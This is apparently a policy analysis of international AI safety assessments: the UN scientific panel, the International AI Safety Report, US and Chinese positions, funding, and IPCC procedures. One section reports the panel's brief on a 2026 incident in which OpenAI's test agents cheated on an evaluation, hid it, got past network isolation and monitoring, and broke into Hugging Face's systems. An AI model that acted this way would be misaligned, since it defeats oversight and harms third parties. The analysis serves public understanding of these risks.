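The headline also reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts", though this is the newspaper's account of the UN's position. The word alone does not show whether the UN meant interests that members had declared and the secretariat was managing, or a failure to follow the rules. A conflict of interest is not in itself misconduct, and the Assembly expected candidates to have some when it required disclosure.

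In a press release of 1 July, the UN called the members "independent of any government, company or institution". It issued the release twelve weeks before the article appeared, so it was not replying to the allegation. The statement does make acknowledging conflicts more awkward, because the disclosure rules cannot guarantee the independence it describes.

A tie to someone who has funded an AI company is weaker than a job at one, but it can still matter if the funder would gain from a favourable finding. Readers could judge this if the UN published the members' declarations, the size of each donation and a record of which members stepped aside from which discussions. At present, a government that dislikes a finding can point to the dispute instead of addressing the evidence.

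### Bengio's two roles

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. He has less power on the panel, where he is one of 40 members who must reach a broad consensus.

Because he knows both projects, he can keep them from duplicating work and from using the same term in different senses, as India, the European Union and Bengio's own team have done with "systemic risk". The UN panel, which had only three months for its work, could also draw on a review that more than 100 experts had just finished.

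The UN panel drew heavily on that review, citing the 2026 edition at least seven times, including for statements on developers' goodwill and on the weakness of current governance. Its references list the edition twice, under two numbers, as if it were two works. An official who finds the same warning in both reports may think that two groups of scientists reached it independently, when the panel was partly repeating the review. A mistake in the review could also pass into the panel's report.

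Ideas can also change as they pass between the two. Bengio and colleagues include the danger of acting too early in their description of the evidence dilemma. The UN panel's executive summary mentions only the opposite danger, that by the time evidence exists "it might be too late". A government that prefers to wait could reasonably object that the most widely translated version of the dilemma omits the danger of acting too early.

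Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* goes further, arguing that Bengio's concern with existential risk has shaped the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and that this definition draws attention away from the people who build them. The criticism fits the definition better than the rest of the report. In the chapter on democracy, which is close to Ressa's work on how online platforms spread disinformation, the panel blames harm mainly on decisions people make about design and deployment.

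The panel could still benefit from Bengio's experience and reduce the risk of repetition by citing the original studies instead of his other report. It could also ask members who have not worked on that report to check the passages that depend on it.

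## The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The UN panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, is about this incident. An annual report or a Key Update summarises many studies, but a brief on one event has to rely on what the people involved disclose. Governments also need it quickly, while they are still deciding how to respond.

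### From the breach to the brief

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent in its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The company could not yet say which AI model was behind the attack, as Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

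Fuller accounts came five weeks later, on 26 August, when OpenAI published an official report on the failures that led to the breach and the research organisation METR released an independent investigation. *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) covered OpenAI's report the same day.

The panel published its brief 26 days after those reports and nearly ten weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. It timed publication for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when world leaders gather in New York. Few scientific assessments appear so soon after the events they describe. To publish this quickly, the panel issued an "advance unedited version". It promised to post any later versions on the same web page, with the earlier ones listed below, so an official who quoted a sentence in September can check whether the panel has since changed it.

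### A wrong goal, the ability and the opportunity

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report has a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. An incident that people stop cannot meet the report's definition, but it might meet the panel's while it lasts. The panel does not say that the incident met its definition. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page for the brief, calls it a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control.

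According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), three conditions combined in the incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. A misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what the system's developers or users intend. The panel writes that the agents cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it, which nobody had asked them to do. They were capable enough to get past network restrictions and into real systems. The environment allowed this because several safeguards failed at once, including network isolation, credential handling and monitoring.

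Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's explanation of why the goal worries it most. When an ordinary AI system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, developers can usually reduce the problem by making the system more competent. But greater competence can make a misaligned system worse, because it becomes better at reaching the wrong goal. The panel traces such goals to training, in which developers reward a system for high scores. The system may learn to earn high scores without doing the task as intended (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring (reward tampering).

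The panel concludes that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. It adds that a local failure could spread across borders, and that no company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. This matters even to governments with no AI industry, because a hospital or bank in their country could be the next victim of another country's test.

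The panel is more careful about the future. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, and it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence of safety. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger but makes no recommendations, so the brief follows the non-prescriptive standard more closely than the July report did. The press release follows it less closely, because it quotes panel member Qinghua Lu saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

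### How far one incident can carry the argument

The panel says it separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. The table sets its main claims out in that way.

| Subject | What happened in 2026 | What the panel extrapolates |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Agents cheated on a test | Current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own |
| Concealment | Agents tried to hide the cheating | More capable agents may be better at hiding what they do |
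| Safeguards | Several failed together | Those designed today may not work once agents can plan around them |
| Human control | People stopped the activity | They may not be able to stop more capable agents |
| Reach | One company's agents entered another's systems | AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security |

The claim about training is well supported if it means that such goals can arise, but one incident cannot show how often they do. Bengio says the incident was not an isolated observation, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during tests. Those disclosures make it less likely that the incident was a freak accident, but they are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use, because cybersecurity tests often involve asking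 a model to break into something.

The press release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is weaker. Earlier in the release, the panel says the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". If OpenAI neglected ordinary precautions, the incident is poor evidence of how well those precautions work when a company takes them. News outlets put the "unravelling" phrase in their headlines and opening lines, so a minister who saw only the coverage would have missed the panel's plainer explanation.

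The damage was also limited. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or software, and said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. The panel's case concerns what more capable agents might do, so it does not depend on how much damage these agents did. But a finance ministry would learn little from this incident about what such incidents cost.

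### Evidence from the company under examination

The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. It does not mention having examined any records itself.

This is less of a problem for the intrusion. Hugging Face could see what happened on its own systems and had no reason to protect OpenAI, so its account is a check on OpenAI's. The claims about goals and concealment are harder to check because they depend on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which OpenAI held. METR offered an outside view of this material, and the panel repeated METR's count of about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. But METR presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to see the material, so METR and the panel might not have noticed if OpenAI had left something out.

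OpenAI also had an interest in how people understood the incident. The company called it a "warning shot" for the world and said its agents had taken dangerous actions that no human directed. It added that many other developers' models would soon be as capable. This account makes the agents look powerful and the problem look like one the whole industry shares. But OpenAI was also admitting that it had let its own agents attack somebody else, and companies seldom invent such admissions.

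In July the panel had warned that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Its first brief also depended on that goodwill, and was based on facts that any government could have read in August. But the panel could have experts from every region interpret those facts, and a government that distrusts OpenAI may give their interpretation more weight than the company's.

Guterres supported the brief on the day it appeared and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. He seems to have seen that the panel needed more contact with the people who hold the evidence, but his invitation gives it no right to see a company's records.

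### Misaligned agents or careless companies

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make the fullest published objection to the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did not fail, because OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak or unenforced, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. In their view, the panel described a familiar failure of secure design as a new and mysterious danger. They also ask why the panel chose to study this incident first.

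Tucker and colleagues' second complaint is that the panel uses language inconsistently. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, but it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group, and compares their reasoning to a pattern from human psychology. Tucker and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning is text that is plausible given its training and the input, so readers should not take it as a record of intentions. In a passage that Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026) quotes in Spanish, the panel calls the agents' conduct malicious because their written reasoning had identified the actions as unauthorised.

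Critics are right that words such as "malicious" and "knowingly" go beyond what the logs can establish, but the main argument does not depend on those words. Logs can still show that agents got around restrictions and hid what they had done, whatever the agents wrote about it. The two sides also disagree less about the cause than they appear to. A system that takes a harmful shortcut to a high score is doing what the panel calls reward hacking, and the panel states that this behaviour follows from companies' choices about training, testing and access.

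The panel and its critics disagree mainly about the remedy. Tucker and colleagues want to hold companies legally liable for the harm they cause, which would give governments grounds to act without taking a position on human extinction. The panel also discusses liability, but sees difficulties in proving what caused a loss, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm. A product regulator may find the critics' proposal more useful, because liability law already exists in most countries. But liability law addresses harm after it happens, and would do less about a disaster that no company could afford to compensate.

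Other outsiders fall between these positions. Saxe, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point in AI safety. He thinks better planning could have limited the breach, though he acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up. Recorded Future, a security company, found that the agents used mostly familiar techniques and treats the incident as both a breakthrough in capability and a failure of control. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* relays Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as happened here, and a true "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. This distinction could help officials, because "loss of control" now covers events of very different severity.

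### The call from more than 20 leaders

On the day the panel published its brief, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Two of the leaders are Finnish and one heads the Commission, so the count of 22 countries in some reports was too high. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries had reached 21 by the next day.

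The leaders want AI to remain "under human direction, oversight and control". They call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability levels. They also warn against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. The signatories include Germany, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

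The statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the levels of capability, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The founders had not settled on an institution. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN but wanted to keep other options open, while Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the subject.

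The leaders did not cite the brief. They mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems, which plainly fits the Hugging Face incident, but they don't name the company or the panel. Both texts came out on the same day, so the leaders had probably agreed on theirs before most of them could read the panel's. The incident itself seems to have influenced them more than the panel's assessment did. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he signed because AI's risks cross borders. The panel makes the same point, but he could easily have got it from the news.

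The panel reached governments more directly on 23 September, when Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complains that he was the only speaker who came from neither a national government nor the industry. It adds that the discussion left out AI's effects on jobs and inequality, and suggests that the Council could also have invited his co-chair, Maria Ressa. The meeting covered only part of what the panel studies, a limitation for countries more worried about being excluded from AI than about losing control of it.

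Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed a further declaration in Paris on 9 November. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the September call and the Security Council meeting among the efforts it builds on, but not the panel's brief. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, the panel's next assessment of an incident could start from evidence that is easier to compare. The companies would still decide, at least at first, what counts as sensitive. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

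Bengio's organisation, LawZero, also signed in Paris. He was entitled to do so because panel members serve in a personal capacity. But a co-chair of a panel that makes no recommendations has now endorsed policy commitments alongside the company whose conduct the panel had just examined, and a critic of either could use that.

Guterres returned to the subject on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* adds that he wanted a multilateral framework by the following year. The panel seems not to have issued a second brief by the time he spoke. Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures*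 reports that the panel's findings on the Hugging Face incident are due to go before governments again at the second Global Dialogue.

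## American opposition and British funding: who keeps the assessments going

The United States had a nominee advising on the first full International AI Safety Report but not on the second. Nine days after the second was published, the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members. Britain commissioned the Safety Report and still provides most of its secretariat. The Safety Report and the UN panel's assessment don't need American approval, but they do need someone to fund and organise the work.

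### How the American position changed

The United States joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and the 2025 edition of the Safety Report names its Department of Commerce. In February 2026 Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the new edition, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The reason is unclear. They may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider retreat, since the United States was also leaving the World Health Organization and the UN's climate panel at about that time.

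American opposition to the UN panel came late. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the UN summary of the August 2025 meeting that created the panel, records no American statement on it. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus. The United States could have demanded a recorded vote. It did so at the same meeting on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against.

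On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. The UN General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. Russia, China and the United States' European allies voted in favour.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
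| Safety Report, January 2025 | Nominee on the advisory panel | Nominee on the advisory panel |
| Resolution creating the UN panel, August 2025 | Did not ask for a vote | Did not ask for a vote |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | Commented on drafts, then declined to back it | Nominee on the advisory panel |
| Appointment of the UN panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| Bilateral AI dialogue, from September 2026 | Takes part | Takes part |

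Ukraine abstained because of the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about this person, saying that, on the information available, the nominee helped to run a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Ukraine also joined a European statement welcoming the panel, so its abstention should not be read as sympathy for the American position.

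### The American case

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, asked for the vote "with sovereignty in mind", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both it and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) quotes her as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

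Lovelace wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century. The United States still took part in some UN bodies. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the unit that inspects UN agencies' spending and management, without anyone requesting a vote.

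The panel cannot regulate or stifle anything, so Lovelace's argument assumes that assessment leads to control. That assumption has some support. The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in a single resolution and gave the Dialogue the aim of strengthening global AI governance. Right after the vote, Spain's representative said that AI requires governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself". The panel's preliminary report then called for legal incentives to make companies develop safer systems, and a suspicious American official could quote this as proof that assessment leads to control.

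The United States would also lose more from any international limits than most of the countries that outvoted it, because so many of the leading developers are based there. President Donald Trump has made this argument more bluntly than Lovelace. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people have to watch. His administration therefore accepts that AI has risks but objects to international bodies managing them.

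### Replies to the American case

António Guterres addressed the fear of control at the panel's first meeting, in March. He told the members that their work was "scientific", whereas the advisory body that had proposed the panel did "policy-oriented" work, and that they were independent of every government, company and institution, including the UN (Guterres, 2026, *AI panel races against time*). These assurances are unlikely to satisfy a government that distrusts the UN, since Guterres chose the 40 names himself and a UN office coordinates the secretariat.

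In his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres stressed that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Careful selection may improve the panel's scientific quality, but it does not answer the complaint that the UN should not be selecting anyone. Lovelace's phrase "as currently constituted" also leaves it unclear what kind of panel, if any, the United States would have accepted.

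Britain supported the panel, and its representative asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. A sceptical government could then check the rules for itself instead of having to trust a promise of independence. The European Union, in a statement joined by 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, called independence essential to the panel's legitimacy.

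The experience of individual governments is partial evidence against the argument that assessment leads to control. India provided a foreword for the 2026 Safety Report, while an official Indian committee advised against a separate AI law. California used the previous edition to justify a law, but its own elected politicians wrote and passed that law. The United States is right that an assessment can strengthen the case for regulation, but each legislature still decides whether to regulate, and the US government can reject a finding without leaving the process that produced it.

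The complaint about the UN's mandate is now harder to defend. Seven months after the vote, the Security Council, which deals with peace and security, invited Bengio to speak about AI. The Assembly had also limited the panel to non-military uses, which excludes many of the subjects that governments guard most closely.

### What the Safety Report lost

American researchers remained central to the 2026 Safety Report. At least ten of the 28 core writers and writing group members, and at least nine of the 24 senior advisers, work at American universities or research organisations, including Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. The UN panel also has two American members: Vipin Kumar, a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguistics expert from the University of Colorado.

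The quality of the science therefore suffered little, if at all. The greater loss is access to the American government. Nominees are responsible for promoting the report's findings at home, and the United States no longer has one. An official in the Department of Commerce can still read the report, but nobody has the job of explaining it to colleagues, and using it openly would mean citing a document that the administration declined to support.

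American withdrawal also makes it harder to fill the largest gap in the evidence, which is unpublished test results on the most capable models. Companies subject to American law hold most of these results. If the federal government backed the assessment, it could press them to share more with the assessment's writers.

A minister in another government who dislikes a finding can now point out that the country with the most advanced AI industry does not back the report. The United States also lost a way to show readers which findings it disputed. Its nominee could have published a dissent, as Ireland's did in 2024, and argued that a chapter exaggerated a risk or ignored the cost of regulation.

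### Why China supports both

China has kept a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel and voted for the UN panel's members. Its representative asked the UN panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI) as a "core issue", and wanted the panel's methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries in different regions and at different stages of development.

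The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered for a large bloc of developing countries, calls for a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection process. Uruguay's representative also said that developing countries must have a fair part in shaping AI governance, and she regretted that anyone had called for a vote.

After the September summit with the United States, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should have a central role in governing AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he presented talks with Washington as part of the same effort. China has an interest in this arrangement because every country has one vote in the General Assembly, where China often works alongside the developing countries' bloc. An emphasis on capacity-building also directs attention to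 access instead of the conduct of developers, including China's own. This is an inference from China's position, and Chinese officials may also believe the reasons they give.

Supporting an assessment has required little of China so far. China has not promised to act on the findings, and no Chinese developer reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. Its support would mean more if Chinese companies shared test results with the writers, or if Chinese regulators cited a finding that was inconvenient for them.

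### Talks between Washington and Beijing

While the United States kept its distance from both assessments, it began discussing AI risks directly with China. The two countries' trade negotiators held the first talks in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, chaired the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

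The two governments use different terms. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to the "China-US AI Dialogue". The difference may be harmless in a press release, but an incident channel will not work well if the two sides use important words differently.

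Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. These are major subjects of the Safety Report that Washington had declined to back seven months earlier. Since the administration is willing to discuss much the same risks with its main rival, it seems to object to who runs the discussion and who takes part.

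In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

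A shared assessment could help the Chinese and American governments agree on definitions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a Chinese state-media account, argues that they must first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. The Safety Report defines loss of control more strictly than the UN panel does, so the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered a call under the report's definition but might have done so under the panel's.

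The same article mentions another way the assessment's ideas could spread. In it, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, says that federal cooperation with China may be slow and that California could build trust and a framework first. California's law draws on a study that adopted the Safety Report's categories of risk. If Chinese officials work with the state, they may encounter those categories, although neither side has said it will use them.

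Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected to exchange the best ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports, Bessent announced their agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. It also falls outside the UN panel's mandate, so the panel could not assess whether either side kept to it.

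According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the summit included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Xi thinks the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Three days before the summit, the US Department of Commerce had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

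The leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue, which the two governments had scheduled for 27 November, according to UDN. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published on 24 November 2026, still described the dialogue as planned. Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Press accounts of the agenda mention neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel. Experts who spoke to VOA expected each government to bring its own assessment of the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about those two views. Such a conversation could help each government understand what the other fears, but neither would have to explain why its view differs from the published evidence. The other 191 UN members would learn only what the two governments chose to announce.

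### Who pays for the work

According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the British government commissioned the Safety Report, and the secretariat in its AI Security Institute provides operational support. The 2026 edition lists 14 people in the secretariat, nine at the institute and five at Mila in Montreal. The British state owns the copyright.

British support leaves the wording to the Chair but makes the project depend on one government's priorities. Neither the Bletchley commission nor the 2024 rules guaranteed a permanent series. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 edition as building on the Bletchley mandate, a looser basis than a new commission from all the countries involved. In his foreword, the British minister Kanishka Narayan does not promise a third edition.

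The series also depends on the AI summits. The first full report came out shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, and the second shortly before the India summit a year later. A summit gives the writers a deadline and an audience of ministers. Without the summits, Britain would need another reason to pay for a new edition each year, and other governments would need another occasion to discuss it.

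The UN panel has a firmer mandate but less certain funding. The Assembly appointed its members until 11 February 2029, while its voluntary contributions have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Spain has an especially large role, since it also led the negotiations on the resolution with Costa Rica and offered to host the first in-person meeting. A panel meant to belong to 193 states would be safer if more of them contributed.

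### If a sponsor left

If Britain withdrew from the Safety Report, the project would lose nine of its 14 secretariat staff and the government that brought the nominees together. Bengio, Mila and the writers could continue for a while. The Open Government Licence lets others reuse most of the report's text, so a new host would not have to start from nothing. But that host would have to persuade the other 28 countries and three organisations to keep their nominees on the project, and agree on rules with them. The first effect of a British withdrawal would probably be a delay to the report.

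Mila's departure would remove fewer staff but weaken the project's main centre outside government. Bengio might be even harder to replace. He also co-chairs the UN panel, so his retirement or a serious dispute over his judgement would affect both assessments, even if every government continued to pay.

No single donor can close the UN panel, because the General Assembly appointed its members. But if Germany or Spain stopped contributing, the panel might have to hold fewer meetings, employ fewer drafters or publish fewer thematic briefs. It would also depend more on the remaining donors, which would give critics more reason to ask what those donors want. Several small contributions from different regions would protect the panel better than one large grant.

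The United States can influence the panel without paying for it, through the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. It has one vote, and in February 2026 only Paraguay voted with it. But UN negotiators often weaken a text to avoid a vote, as they did in 2025 when they left the panel's rules vague. The panel's supporters will have to decide whether to offer Washington such concessions again or give the panel clearer rules and accept another divided vote.

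## The climate panel: governments approve every line of the summary

Governments have much more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) than over either AI assessment. The IPCC's 195 member governments decide what a report will cover, comment on drafts, and must agree to every sentence of the summary for policymakers, the short version written for officials. Scientists remain responsible for the chapters it summarizes. A full cycle of reports takes five to seven years.

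The IPCC, which the United Nations established in 1988, has completed six assessments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* links them closely to the main climate agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for developed countries, and the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C.

### From the outline to the final text

A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then meet in a plenary session to decide whether to commission the report and to agree on its scope, outline, budget and schedule, under procedures last amended by the IPCC (2013). This gives them a chance to exclude a subject before the writing starts. *Governmental approval*, a study of how governments shape the reports, describes opposition to terms such as "fossil fuel", partly because oil-producing countries wanted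 to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

Governments also nominate authors, as do observer organisations such as universities, but neither appoints them. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation (ways of limiting it). Each group has a bureau of elected officers, which chooses the authors from the nominations and can add other experts known for their publications. The bureau has to balance regions, genders and scientific views. An author team should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more.

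The authors write a first draft, and other experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it. Governments join the experts in reviewing the second draft, and each government sends one combined set of comments. The authors must take account of the comments, and review editors, who cannot have written or reviewed the chapter themselves, check that they do. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see who asked for a change and how the authors responded. The International AI Safety Report does not publish its reviewers' comments.

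The volume of comments helps explain why an assessment cycle takes so long. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, a study of who understands the IPCC's findings, reports that the work involved 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments.

Governments endorse the finished texts in three different ways, which the IPCC (2024) explains in a fact sheet.

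| Text | Procedure | What governments agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for policymakers | Approval | Every line |
| Longer part of the synthesis report, which combines the working groups' findings | Adoption | Each section |
| Chapters and technical summary | Acceptance | That the text as a whole is comprehensive, objective and balanced |

The chapters' cover must state that governments accepted them but did not approve them in detail. If the chapters do not match the approved summary, the authors may have to change the chapters, but only as far as consistency requires, and they must list every change in writing.

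Governments approve the summary line by line in a large meeting with the authors present. The chair shows a sentence on a screen and asks for comments. Delegates propose amendments, and the authors check whether the chapters support them. The sentence passes only if it agrees with the chapters and no government objects. The authors can therefore block false additions, but a delegate can still get a true statement removed by objecting to it.

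Delegates comment on an earlier version in writing, but they often receive the final draft only a day or even an hour before the session opens, according to *Politics of approval*, a study of these meetings. A large delegation can divide the text among specialists, while a delegate who comes alone has to follow all of it.

### Berlin, April 2014

The working group on mitigation met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014 to approve its summary for the fifth assessment. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records more than 605 participants, including representatives of 107 governments. Nearly half of the IPCC's 195 member governments were therefore absent, so approval by all 195 means in practice that no government in the room objected.

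John Broome, an Oxford philosopher, was one of the authors. His paper *A philosopher at the IPCC* (Broome, 2014) describes five days spent on a summary, about 30 pages long, of a 2,000-page report. Close to midnight on the fourth day, with three-quarters of the text still to be agreed, one delegation asked to replace "in the first half of the century" with "before 2050", which led to several minutes of discussion.

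The full meeting could not agree on Broome's section, which dealt with ethics, so the authors went to a smaller room with delegates from tens of countries and spent three and a half days on a single page. Several delegates sent photographs of the screen to their governments and took instructions by phone. The main dispute was whether to mention a right to development, as developing countries wanted. The text grew to three pages and survived in a weakened form.

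The most dramatic dispute came on the last night, over figures that showed emissions by countries' income. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the draft sorted countries into four income groups. Emissions from the upper-middle-income group, which then included China and Brazil, had soared in the previous decade. Emissions from industrialised countries had started to level off, although those countries had emitted the most since the industrial revolution.

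Broome writes that a coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on removing every figure that grouped countries by income. David Victor, a political scientist and fellow author, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia as objectors (Howard, 2014, *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*). Other countries strongly opposed the deletion but could not prevent it.

Governments were to negotiate a new climate agreement in Paris the following year, and they expected other negotiators to quote the summary. Emerging economies did not want a figure that made them look responsible for most of the recent growth in emissions. Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*, explains that industrialised countries were also uneasy, because the same material drew attention to their historical responsibility. Some governments also objected on scientific grounds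 that the income groups were broad and that energy policy and other factors besides income affect a country's emissions.

Saudi Arabia probably had another reason. The 1992 climate convention treats it as a developing country with lighter duties, but a classification by income would have placed it among the rich countries.

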